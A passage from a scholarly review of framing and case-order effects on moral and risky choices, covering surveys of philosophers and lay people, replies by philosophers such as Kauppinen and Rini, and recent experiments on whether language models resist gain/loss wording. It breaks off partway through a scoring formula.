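Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates. Each participant answered two problems modelled on the disease problem. In one, a disease threatened 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The other offered a similar choice about a nuclear meltdown. Each participant read one problem worded in terms of people who would "be saved" and the other in terms of people who would "die", in random order.

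Instructions asked half the participants to reflect, weigh arguments on both sides, and consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". This last request comes close to telling people to look for effects of wording. These participants then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, a gap of 47 points. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%, a gap of 40 points. The philosophers' gap was 7 points larger, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so they may have been slightly less affected than the other academics or considerably more. These results make it unlikely that philosophers have the strong protection that the expertise defence requires.

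The instructions slowed people down without reliably reducing the framing effect. The median time on the first problem rose from 45 seconds to 77, but the increase includes the compulsory 15 seconds and perhaps some time spent reading the instructions. With both groups combined, the framing effect was about 42 points, and the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point reduction. Reflection therefore probably didn't halve the effect, but it could have reduced it by a few points. For philosophers alone, the experiment had about a 30% chance of missing even a 20-point reduction.

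The instructions to reflect did have some effect on participants' thinking, because they changed answers to another part of the survey. In that part, participants read two cases and rated how morally bad it was in each to save five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life. One case was Switch, in which the agent diverts the boxcar onto a side-track where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which the agent pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops someone into its path through a trapdoor. Of those told to reflect, 39% rated the two cases as equally bad, compared with 54% of the rest.

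Reflection changed some moral verdicts, but it did not make these ratings less dependent on the order of the cases. Changing the order, like changing the frame, leaves the facts the same. Kauppinen reports in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that, among philosophers instructed to reflect, about 23% rated pushing the man and diverting the boxcar as equally bad when they read Switch first, compared with 39% when they read it second.

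Knowing about framing effects didn't noticeably reduce them either. Of the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with such effects and 13% claimed expertise on them, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't find smaller effects in either group. The result for the larger group is more informative, because only about 65 philosophers claimed expertise and the margin of error on their framing gap is more than 20 points. That result also fits earlier research on other professionals, including a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did.

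### How answers changed on the second problem

The odds ratios that Schwitzgebel and Cushman report imply that the framing gap was close to zero on the second problem, which had the opposite wording from the first. By that estimate, about 60% of participants chose the risky option under the "die" wording, down from 82% when that wording came first. Just under 60% chose it under the "saved" wording, up from 39% when that wording came first.

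This might look like a successful correction, as if seeing both wordings had led people to a stable view. But a wish to be consistent could produce the same figures. Suppose that half the participants repeat whatever they chose the first time, while the other half respond to the new wording just as people did on the first problem. Among those who read the "die" wording second, the share choosing the risky option would be

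0.5 × 39% + 0.5 × 82% ≈ 60%

and the sum is the same for those who read the "saved" wording second. The gap disappears even though nobody has corrected anything, because half the answers follow the wording people have just read and the other half follow the wording they read before.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman use the shift to question Mandel's explanation that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". They argue that if this reading caused the effect, the same words should produce the same answers wherever they appear. They would also expect experts to know that the numbers are meant to be exact. The argument has some force, but a reader who took the number as a minimum might still repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent.

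### Whether judging cases changes people's principles

If people reason to defend verdicts they have already reached, the cases they happen to judge should affect the principles they then endorse. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found such an effect on philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. It is a standard explanation of why diverting the boxcar might be permissible and pushing the man might not.

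People who judge Push first tend to condemn it and then Switch as well. People who judge Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push, so they have a difference to explain. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first, although all of them had read the same cases by the time they answered. Endorsement was 70% when the order of another pair of cases also encouraged people to draw distinctions, and 28% when both orders discouraged it. Ethics specialists with doctorates shifted almost as much, from 62% to 29%.

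Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophical skill in such cases is largely skill at choosing principles to rationalize verdicts. The later evidence is more mixed. The 2015 survey did not reproduce the effect of order, although it did find some effects of whether people had read Push or Drop:

| Comparison | Answer counted | Philosophers | Non-philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: Switch first or Push first | Endorses double effect | 62% and 46% | No clear difference |
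| 2015: Switch first or second | Endorses double effect | 59% and 62% | 51% and 58% |
| 2015: read Push or read Drop | Endorses double effect | 63% and 57% | 60% and 50% |
| 2015: read Push or read Drop | Says harming in a personal way is better | 22% and 32% | 25% and 30% |

In the later survey, the clearest sign of rationalization is that non-philosophers who had read Push were more likely to endorse the doctrine. Push and Drop are alike under the doctrine, because both use a person's death as a means. Push probably seems worse because of the physical contact. The doctrine may have appealed to these readers because it offered a respectable explanation for a reaction with another cause. Philosophers who had read Push also leaned towards endorsing the doctrine, but not reliably.

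Their shift on personal harm is harder to interpret. Push is an example of personal harm, so a philosopher who has just judged it may have learned something relevant to the principle. Deriving principles from verdicts about cases is also a recognized method in ethics, an objection a reader raised to Schwitzgebel. The method becomes suspect when the verdicts depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the cases, but the effect of order on verdicts failed to replicate.

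Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that their later survey, unlike the original, put the disease and meltdown problems before the questions about principles and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter. Kauppinen takes the failure to replicate the order effect as a reason for optimism about philosophers' principles. For now, the claim that order changes which principles philosophers endorse rests mainly on one experiment.

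### Four ways of making lay people reflect

Kneer and colleagues wanted to know whether reflection changes lay people's verdicts on philosophical cases, and whether it brings them closer to those of most philosophers. They recruited over 1,800 people online and used four cases:

| Case | Question | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| A woman reads the right time from a stopped clock | Does she know the time? | 179, then 264 in a follow-up |
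| A student gives the right date in an exam without much conviction | Did she know it? Or: did she believe it? | 385 |
| A film executive adopts a policy that will make films better or worse | Did he know, or believe, that it would? | 701 |
| A man called Gödel is famous for a theorem he stole | Whom does someone who knows only of his fame mean by "Gödel"? | 274 |

A control group simply answered. Other participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, expected double pay for a correct answer, knew they would have to explain their answer in detail, or first solved a mathematical puzzle to put them in an analytical frame of mind. The follow-up on the clock case used only the control, payment and explanation conditions. The basic pay was 20 to 50 cents, so doubling it was a modest incentive.

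Across the five experiments, these methods had almost no detectable effect. Kneer and colleagues count two differences among 18 comparisons with a control group, both in the follow-up on the clock. Payment and explanation each made people more willing to say that the woman knew the time, which most philosophers deny. Taken separately, only the payment result was statistically significant. In the original experiment, both methods had seemed to push answers the other way, so chance is a likely explanation. People who took longer or preferred analytical thinking also showed no consistent difference in their answers. The experiments could have detected moderate effects, but not small ones.

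These experiments tested whether reflection changes verdicts, not whether it reduces framing effects, because none compared equivalent wordings of the same question. The versions differed in substance, such as whether someone knows a date or only believes it, or whether films get better or worse. None of the cases asked for a moral verdict either. Three concern knowledge or belief, and the fourth concerns what a name refers to.

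In the film case, people were much more willing to say that the executive knew or believed his policy would have the predicted effect when it made the films worse. If reflection had lowered ratings in that version and raised them by the same amount in the other, the difference would have shrunk while the average stayed the same. Kneer and colleagues' statistical result for their four methods concerns average ratings, so it doesn't rule this out.

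Their own explanation is that reflection changes people's answers when they can see that they are wrong by their own standards, as in the bat-and-ball problem. When people feel confident and have made no error they would recognize, reflection only gives them arguments for the answer they already have. This would also explain why philosophers' answers to the disease problem still depended on its wording, since seeing only one version gives them no sign of error. But the explanation can't be true of all moral cases, because reflection made people in the 2015 survey more likely to distinguish between the boxcar cases.

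### Later studies of moral philosophers

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, came closer to testing the wording of a moral verdict. They gave ethicists and lay people five scenarios, each designed to test a different bias. In one, Carl sees a shark approaching five swimmers. He could draw it towards himself by making loud noises, but it would then kill a fisherman in its way. After reading about both outcomes, participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. For some, the statement they rated ended by mentioning that the five would be saved, and for others that the fisherman would be killed.

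The wording reliably affected lay people's ratings of this case but not ethicists'. In a version of the disease problem, it affected both groups. With all five scenarios combined, wording significantly affected both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. The preprint of the same study, Wiegmann and Horvath's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (2020), reports that ethicists were less biased than lay people in the shark and disease cases. Wiegmann later acknowledged that, after correction for multiple comparisons, the ethicists' advantage would remain significant only in the disease case.

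This conflicts with the 2015 survey, in which philosophers had no advantage on the disease problem. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the conflict came from sampling error or from differences in the participants or materials. Ethicists may be somewhat less sensitive than lay people to some wordings, but the evidence isn't consistent enough to predict which ones. The study also didn't vary how much people reflected, so any advantage could come from the kind of people who become ethicists or from already knowing the cases.

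Other studies of experts have tested influences that are less clearly matters of wording. In *Moral Intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers answered differently when a case described them, rather than someone else, as the person who had to act. Horvath and Wiegmann also tested this and think the effect is probably not real. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that adding options to a trolley problem made people more favourable to pushing the man, and that ethicists were no less susceptible than lay people.

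Most of these studies identify experts by their degrees or self-descriptions. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* instead used a validated test of knowledge about the free will debate. Even people with verified expertise gave answers that varied with how extraverted they were. An apparently irrelevant influence therefore remained when expertise was measured more carefully, though this was an effect of personality rather than wording.

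### Whether the experiments tested the right kind of reflection

Defenders of philosophical judgment can reply that none of this was real reflection. Kneer and colleagues distinguish thin reflection, which requires only attention and mental effort, from thicker kinds that also require something further, such as Kauppinen's dialogue. Delays and small payments can encourage only the thin kind.

Kneer and colleagues accept that thicker reflection might change people's judgments. They object that the reflection defence sounds plausible because everyone prefers careful judgments to gut reactions, and that this preference doesn't support a more demanding standard. They argue that philosophers don't meet such a standard themselves, citing Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described someone with a justified true belief that he thought did not amount to knowledge. They argue that neither Gettier nor his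 readers needed to compare the case with others before reaching that verdict. Philosophers made those comparisons later, when they tried to explain it.

Kauppinen replies that the anonymous surveys removed the context and incentive that make philosophical thinking work. A philosopher normally considers a case to test a particular principle, with the competing views and related cases in mind, and risks embarrassment if the judgment is careless. He also objects to asking how bad an act is when philosophers want to know whether it is permissible, since one of two forbidden acts can be worse than the other.

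Kauppinen explains order effects by what people have most clearly in mind. Reading Push first draws attention to the reason not to harm someone, which then influences the weaker intuition about Switch. A frame could work similarly by drawing attention to survivors or deaths. Kauppinen expects such effects to fade when philosophers compare many cases and critics challenge their verdicts. But the 2015 survey asked people to consider variants and other descriptions, and this did not reduce the effects. If he is right, the effects must fade because of the theoretical context, the critics or much more time. He also doubts that anyone can test for this expertise except by using their own judgment to assess other people's judgments, which makes his defence hard to check.

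Criticism will also miss a mistake that everyone shares. Mike Otsuka, replying to Schwitzgebel, suggested that philosophers may accept diverting the trolley in one well-known variant because they first met it alongside the original Switch case. When he introduced students to a similar variant after a case like Push, most of those who gave an opinion rejected it. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order in which the papers presented the cases and the conclusions they reached. Otsuka's suggestion remains a conjecture, but it shows how the way cases were first presented could influence a whole profession.

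Rini raises a different objection in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. Philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years should report their established opinion regardless of the order of the cases. If some philosophers' answers change with the order, the surveys may have recorded passing reactions rather than the stable, confident judgments that philosophers aim to use in building theories. On this view, philosophers' intuitions may be no better than anyone else's, but philosophers may still be better at deciding which intuitions to trust.

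Participants in the 2015 survey reported whether they had held a stable opinion beforehand, which tested part of this objection. Those who said yes were no less affected by order, so either their opinions were less stable than they thought or having a stable opinion does little to reduce the effect. Rini also argues that fewer than half of philosophers were affected in 2012, because endorsement of the doctrine of double effect changed by 42 percentage points between the two most different orders. But if order pushed some philosophers in the opposite direction, the true share was higher.

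The cases themselves may also be unusually hard. Edouard Machery, whose account Kauppinen discusses, argues that philosophical cases differ from those people have learned to judge, and that they separate features that normally go together. For example, violence usually does more harm than good, but in Push it saves four lives overall. If that is why presentation matters so much, everyday verdicts about lying or cruelty may be more stable. That would not help philosophers who rely on the unusual cases. The explanation also fits the disease problem less well, because a choice between a certain and a risky rescue doesn't separate violence from its usual effects.

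One reader suggested to Schwitzgebel a more demanding experiment, in which researchers would tell philosophers about order effects and let them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might well reduce the effects. But he thought it could also enlarge them, because people who know their answers may conflict have an even stronger motive to make the second match the first.

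## Comparing or rewriting the wordings before judging

Someone who reads only one version of a framed case has little reason to suspect the wording. If that is why deliberation fails, it should work better when people see both versions, or a common description that replaces them. Psychologists have tried showing people both versions, and computer scientists have tried rewriting the question for language models, which normally see only one wording per conversation. Both methods make answers more consistent, but often for reasons that have little to do with better judgment.

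### One version or both

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven framed problems, each in one wording. They asked half the students to briefly state their reason for each choice. They also used a questionnaire to measure every student's need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

LeBoeuf and Shafir found framing effects in all seven problems. In the disease problem, 28% of students chose the risky programme when they read about lives saved, and 68% did when they read about deaths. Only one of the 28 interactions tested among wording, reasons and need for cognition was significant, and it went against the view that reasoning corrects framing effects. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the wording affected students who gave reasons but not those who gave none.

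Two of the problems were about fairness, which brings them closer to moral judgment than most framing research. One concerned a tax allowance for children. Students tended to want the poor to receive more than the rich when the allowance was described as a benefit for larger families. When it was described as a surcharge on smaller families, they tended to want the poor to pay less, which amounts to a smaller allowance. On a scale from −1 (a smaller allowance for the poor) to 1 (a larger one), answers averaged 0.45 with the benefit wording and −0.90 with the surcharge wording. In the other problem, students thought a pay cut was less fair than a raise below inflation, although workers lost purchasing power either way. Giving reasons did not reliably reduce either effect.

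The test for any one problem was not very sensitive. With 234 students answering the disease problem, the margin of error on a change in the gap was about 24 points either way, so giving reasons could have halved the effect without a detectable difference in the results. The results across all seven problems are more informative: on average, 63% of a student's answers followed the wording, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no influence. This percentage was unrelated to need for cognition (r = 0.02, margin of error about 0.10).

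In a second experiment, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. Need for cognition again made no difference to how strongly the wording affected their first answers. But 79% of students with a high need for cognition chose the same programme both times, compared with 65% of those with a low one. The result was similar (68% and 56%) for an election problem whose two versions differed in which candidate represented the status quo.

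Research on cognitive ability shows much the same pattern. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) report seven studies in which many biases, including framing effects, were uncorrelated with ability in between-subjects designs. Their 1998 study found that people of higher ability were less prone to framing, but its participants saw both versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that the 1998 study did not report whether people of higher ability were less affected by the framing of the first version they saw. According to *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, every study that has linked greater cognitive capacity to smaller framing effects in risky choices used a within-subjects design.

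Even this advantage may depend on how easily people recognize the second version. When Levin and colleagues presented the two versions a week apart, need for cognition no longer predicted who answered consistently.

### Whether consistent answers are better answers

LeBoeuf and Shafir call the greater consistency of thoughtful students "an artifact of sorts", because the first wording had influenced them as much as anyone else. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the wording's effect on second answers. Overall, 28% of students switched programmes, three quarters of them in the usual direction. That is 21% one way and 7% the other, so the gap between the two versions was 14 points when both answers are counted. On first answers alone, it was 32 points. If equal numbers of students saw each version first, 14 is the average of the gaps on first and second answers, so the gap on second answers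 must have been about −4 points.

The wording of the second version therefore had almost no net effect, as with the philosophers who answered a second, reworded problem. Like the philosophers, the students may have reached a considered view or just repeated their first answer.

Changing the order of the versions can help distinguish these two explanations. The order shouldn't matter if people translate both versions into a common form before deciding, but it will if they stick to their first reaction. Suppose 72% of those who read about lives saved first choose the certain programme both times, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths first, and everyone else chooses the risky programme both times. Nobody would have contradicted themselves, but the wording they read first would have influenced their choices as much as the wording did in 1981.

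In the main experiment of *Framing, Fast and Slow*, by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, 1,846 people answered both wordings of six kinds of framing problem, either side by side or at least a day apart. People were more consistent when they saw the wordings side by side. But a separate study varied which version came first on the page, and people who read the gain version first moved towards choosing the certain option in both versions. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people had anchored on the version they read first.

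The main experiment also varied how quickly people decided. With both wordings on the page, people who had to decide fast were less consistent than a control group, but those who had to decide slowly were not detectably more consistent than the control group. People seem to need some time to use the comparison.

One of their results fits the corrective view better. People who did well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were more consistent, especially when they saw the wordings side by side. They were also more consistent when the wordings came on different days, which is harder to explain if reflective people benefit only from seeing the wordings together. But they may have remembered the first version better.

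People can still answer inconsistently when they see both versions. In Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, framing effects appeared even when nothing separated the two versions, and attempts to hide the connection between them made little difference. Anyone who noticed the connection and mainly wanted to look consistent could easily have given matching answers. Aczel and colleagues think their results favour accounts on which the two versions are not really identical, which is close to the view that some framing effects are reasonable.

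Matching answers to the two versions are therefore weak evidence of good judgment. An experimenter could learn more by showing people both versions in random order before they answer, then checking whether the order still affects their choice.

### Letting a model read more before it chooses

When a model is given each wording in a separate conversation, matching answers cannot result from an effort to look consistent. But the model also cannot compare wordings unless something in the conversation supplies a second one.

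*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026) describes an experiment that varied how much extra information models could get before choosing between a safe and a risky option. The six models answered without a reasoning step. The scenarios involved a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire, each worded once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. The safe option preserved a third of what was at stake, while the risky option preserved everything or nothing. In one condition the models had no extra information. In the others, they could open up to two, three or four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

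The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

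Without cards, the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points. With cards, they were smaller in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with four cards, where the gap grew from 60 to 66 points. That increase could be chance, since the margin of error is about 13 points, but the increase from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four is well outside the margin.

It is hard to tell what caused the reductions. One card described outcomes as kept or saved, and another described them as lost, so a model that opened both had read both wordings. But most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, such as side effects or a later start.

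Reasons against the gamble can close the gap between the two wordings without making a model less sensitive to wording. With no cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every gain-worded run and in 38% of loss-worded runs. With four cards, the loss-worded figure rose to 96%. The gain-worded figure was already at its maximum, so a general push towards safety could only narrow the gap. GPT-4o-mini could become more cautious under both wordings, and it did so without becoming more consistent. Its safe choices rose from 83% to 100% under gain wording and from 23% to 34% under loss wording.

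The prompt format also changed. With no cards, a model answered immediately, but with cards it first named the ones it wanted and then answered in a second step. Comparing a limit of two cards with a limit of four avoids this problem, since both use two steps. When the limit rose from two to four, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini. So allowing more reading did not reliably reduce the gap, even when the format stayed the same.

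With cards, the wording still influenced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mainly in the outbreak scenario, the only one about human lives. They chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs in which it meant 400 certain deaths, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, the two models' gaps with cards were 3 points or less. The models may have recognized the disease problem, or the explicit mention of deaths may have mattered. Either way, results about money and equipment could overstate how consistent a model is about lives.

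The researchers also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students. The gap was 19 points when they opened at most one card before deciding, and there was no clear gap when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and they all saw the two gain-worded scenarios first, so the difference may not be due to the cards.

### Putting probabilities in a standard form

A more direct approach is to rewrite the question before giving it to the model. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tests a method called probability canonicalization on requests for advice about health, money, education and legal disputes. In one request, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that there won't be one. The model answers yes, no or "uncertain".

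The method works as follows:

1. Take the sentence that states the probability.
2. Subtract the figure from 100% to get the probability of the opposite outcome.
3. Replace the sentence with one that states both, such as a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome.
4. Ask the model for its recommendation.

The researchers tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 32 scenarios. The share of recommendations that differed between gain and loss wordings fell from 34.20% to 6.68%. But the two prompts are identical after the third step, so any remaining difference is due to chance. When the models answered an identical prompt again, their recommendations changed at about the same rate, 7.12% of the time.

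Canonicalization therefore removes the framing effect by removing the differences in wording. This is useful for advice services, because software can rewrite users' questions automatically, but it is not evidence that a model can resist the influence of wording by thinking about it. In DeKay's experiment on people, by contrast, the two versions still used different words even when the descriptions were complete, and a gap of 10 points remained.

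Another condition in the study is a better test of thinking. The researchers kept the original wording and told the models to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the phrasing was positive or negative. Recommendations then differed between the two phrasings 22.83% of the time. If about 7% would differ by chance, the instruction removed roughly two fifths of the framing effect.

The test may underestimate what such an instruction can do. The required answer format put the recommendation first and the explanation last, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to give its recommendation before it could write the restatement.

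Rewriting could also bias the recommendations, because the standard sentence always mentions the good outcome first. If this shifted every recommendation in the same direction, comparing the wordings would not reveal it. The study also concerns advice rather than moral verdicts. In the full test of seven models, the wording changed the recommendation in 32% of cases, but most of these changes were between a definite recommendation and "uncertain", and a yes or no was reversed in fewer than 1% of cases.

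### Having the model ask the opposite question

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) have the model produce the second wording itself, with the aim of reducing social bias. In one test question, a man and a woman are the last people left at a party. The model has to say who was acting calmly in one version and who was acting irrationally in the other. The story gives no evidence for either, so the correct answer to both is "unknown".

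The method uses the model four times:

1. The model answers the question as given.
2. It rewrites the question, replacing the evaluative phrase with its opposite.
3. It reads both questions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently. The guideline has to say that traits such as gender, race and age must never affect the answer, and that the model should fall back on a phrase like "cannot determine" when there is too little evidence.
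4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Lim and colleagues compare the first answer to fast thinking and the later steps to slow thinking. They measure success by framing disparity, a model's bias score under positive wording minus its score under negative wording. This differs from the framing gap because the disparity can be zero even when a model's answers depend heavily on the wording, if a change of wording alters its answers about men and women in the same way.

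Across eight fairly small models, DeFrame reduced the disparity by 92% on average on questions like the one about the party. But "unknown" was the right answer to all of these questions, and the third step recommends answering "unknown" when in doubt. The models may have become consistent because of that instruction.

Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the disparity, ignoring its direction, was:

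| Method | Questions about disability | Questions about gender | Questions about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The model checks its answer for bias | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| It also writes a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| It also rewrites the question | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Considering the opposite question clearly helped with disability but added almost nothing for gender or race once the model had a guideline. Seeing a second wording therefore explains only part of the improvement.

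Another of their tests is closer to moral judgment and has no "unknown" option. Models make yes-or-no decisions about such things as insurance claims and organ transplants, and the test measures whether they treat otherwise identical people differently. DeFrame reduced the size of the disparity between women and men in five of the eight models and increased it in three. The average fell from 0.17 to 0.07, but nearly all of that drop came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the average would have fallen only from 0.08 to 0.07.

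### A transplant decision worked through

One of these decisions concerns a 20-year-old woman with severe kidney disease. She has been on dialysis for over a year, her health is declining, and a donor kidney is a very close match. Kidneys are scarce, the waiting list is long, and surgeons have only a limited time to use this one. The original question is whether she should have priority for the transplant, and the reworded question is whether she should have lower priority.

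If the model answered yes to the original question, DeFrame would then have it write the opposite question. Answering yes to both would be a contradiction, but the model could reasonably answer no to both, because the patient could keep her present place on the list. A test that expects opposite answers would count two no answers as inconsistent.

Next, the model writes its guideline, which must say that age can never affect the answer. People disagree about whether a younger patient should have some priority because she may have more years to gain, so the guideline settles part of the moral question in advance. The fallback phrase, that the answer cannot be determined, is also less suitable here than in the party question, because the hospital still has to decide before the kidney becomes unusable. The model may well reach a consistent verdict, but partly because the guideline has ruled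 out some considerations.

A rewrite modelled on canonicalization would instead describe what happens under each decision:

> If the hospital gives her the kidney, she has the transplant now and another suitable patient keeps waiting. If it does not, the other patient has the transplant and she stays on dialysis. Who should receive the kidney?

If every user's question were rewritten as this text, the original wording could no longer affect the model's verdict. But the original mentions only a waiting list, and the new text makes the other patient more prominent, so the verdicts might become less favourable to the young woman. That could be an improvement, since the other patient's interests matter too, but a framing gap of zero would not show whether it was.

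To check how much the rewriting matters, a researcher could ask several people to write neutral versions independently, some starting from each of the original questions, and have the model judge each version in a separate conversation. If its verdicts agreed, the choice of neutral version would probably matter little; otherwise, the writer's choice of words would influence the verdict as the original wording did.

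## Reasoning models on choices worded as gains or losses

Those experiments changed what a model reads before it chooses. A reasoning model might not need such changes, because it can restate the problem for itself. Two studies from 2026 tested this with choices about money and management, and their results seem to conflict. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models, unlike conversational ones, were insensitive to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that reasoning models were no less biased than their conversational counterparts and that more reasoning did not reliably help. Both studies included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among their reasoning models, so differences in the tasks and scoring probably explain the conflict.

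### Gambles that changed sign

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 Americans three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

The loss versions, as listed in the appendix, put "lose" before the same amounts, which changes the facts as well as the wording. Someone who wins $3,500 is $7,000 better off than someone who loses it, so description invariance doesn't require the same answer to both versions.

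A true rewording would keep the final outcomes fixed. For the second pair, an experimenter could hand over $5,000 and then offer a choice between losing $1,500 for certain and a 20% chance of losing everything. These options have the same final sums and probabilities as the original gain version.

The scoring formula allows for the change of sign. If p is the share of answers that choose option A, the score for a question is

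consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

and the study averages this over questions. A model gets full marks if it prefers A for gains and B for losses to the same degree. That is right for an agent that always picks the option with the better average, since the larger average gain becomes the larger average loss. But quite different ways of choosing also get full marks. For the second pair, the scores would be:

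| Way of choosing | Gain version | Loss version | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better average | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
| Play safe with gains, gamble with losses | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Either | Either | 1 |
| Always avoid risk | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |

The second row is the pattern that prospect theory predicts and that underlies the usual framing effect. Only a person whose attitude to risk never changes fails, so a high score doesn't show that a model ignores whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss.

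Ge and colleagues were surprised that people scored as more consistent than conversational models. The formula may also explain this result, because a group that splits evenly in both versions gets a perfect score. People were less decisive as a group than the models, and when the options included their probabilities, the best-fitting account of people's choices between losses was close to random.

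The study's correlations are better evidence than its consistency score. Across all the questions, the leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always picks the option with the better average outcome. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. That agent would also give the same answer to the true rewording above, because the gamble's average is still better by $500. The results therefore suggest that reasoning models would resist framing in gambles like these, although the study didn't test this directly.

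That prediction holds only when one option has the better average. In the disease problem, the two programmes have the same average, so a model that compares averages has to choose on some other basis, which may be the wording.

### Mathematical training or written calculation

The best evidence that mathematical training explains the difference between the two groups comes from open models, whose developers publish several versions from the same family. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices in which one number measures how reliably the model picks the option it values more. It runs from 0.01, which is close to random choice, to 1,000. For losses with stated probabilities, the results were:

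| Family | Conversational version | Reasoning or mathematical version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 121 | 1,000 |

The differences are large, but they could come from the reasoning version's different training or from the extra work it writes out before answering. A conversational model told to reply with only "A" or "B" can't write out any work first, regardless of its training.

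The Olmo models suggest that the training may not be enough on its own. The thinking version followed the averages almost perfectly after its first stage of training, in which it learned from example answers. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, made no systematic difference. The conversational version started from the same early thinking model, but its choices followed the averages less reliably. Either its later training weakened the skill, or the skill depends on writing out the calculation. Testing the same weights with thinking on and off would help separate these explanations.

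The study also compared asking models for only a choice, a choice with one sentence of explanation, or a choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence brought most models closer to the better averages than asking for no explanation. Asking for mathematics often moved them away again, especially the conversational models. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues group with the conversational models, did worse with either kind of explanation.

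This is some evidence that requiring a justification can affect a model's choices, but it concerns how well those choices match the averages, not whether they depend on a frame. The instruction also mentioned the choice before the explanation. A conversational model that followed that order would have chosen before writing its reasons, so the improvement could come from the request itself rather than the written reasons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it.

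### A score for six kinds of bias

Kraishan used 30 short management scenarios from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Five scenarios test each of six biases: framing, anchoring, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, which adds or changes something that should make no difference.

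In one of the benchmark's anchoring items, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company decides how much to allocate to promoting a new service on social media. The answers run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. This anchor is arbitrary, but people tend to shift their estimates towards such numbers.

Kraishan's score for an item is

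s = k × (treatment average − control average) / (n − 1)

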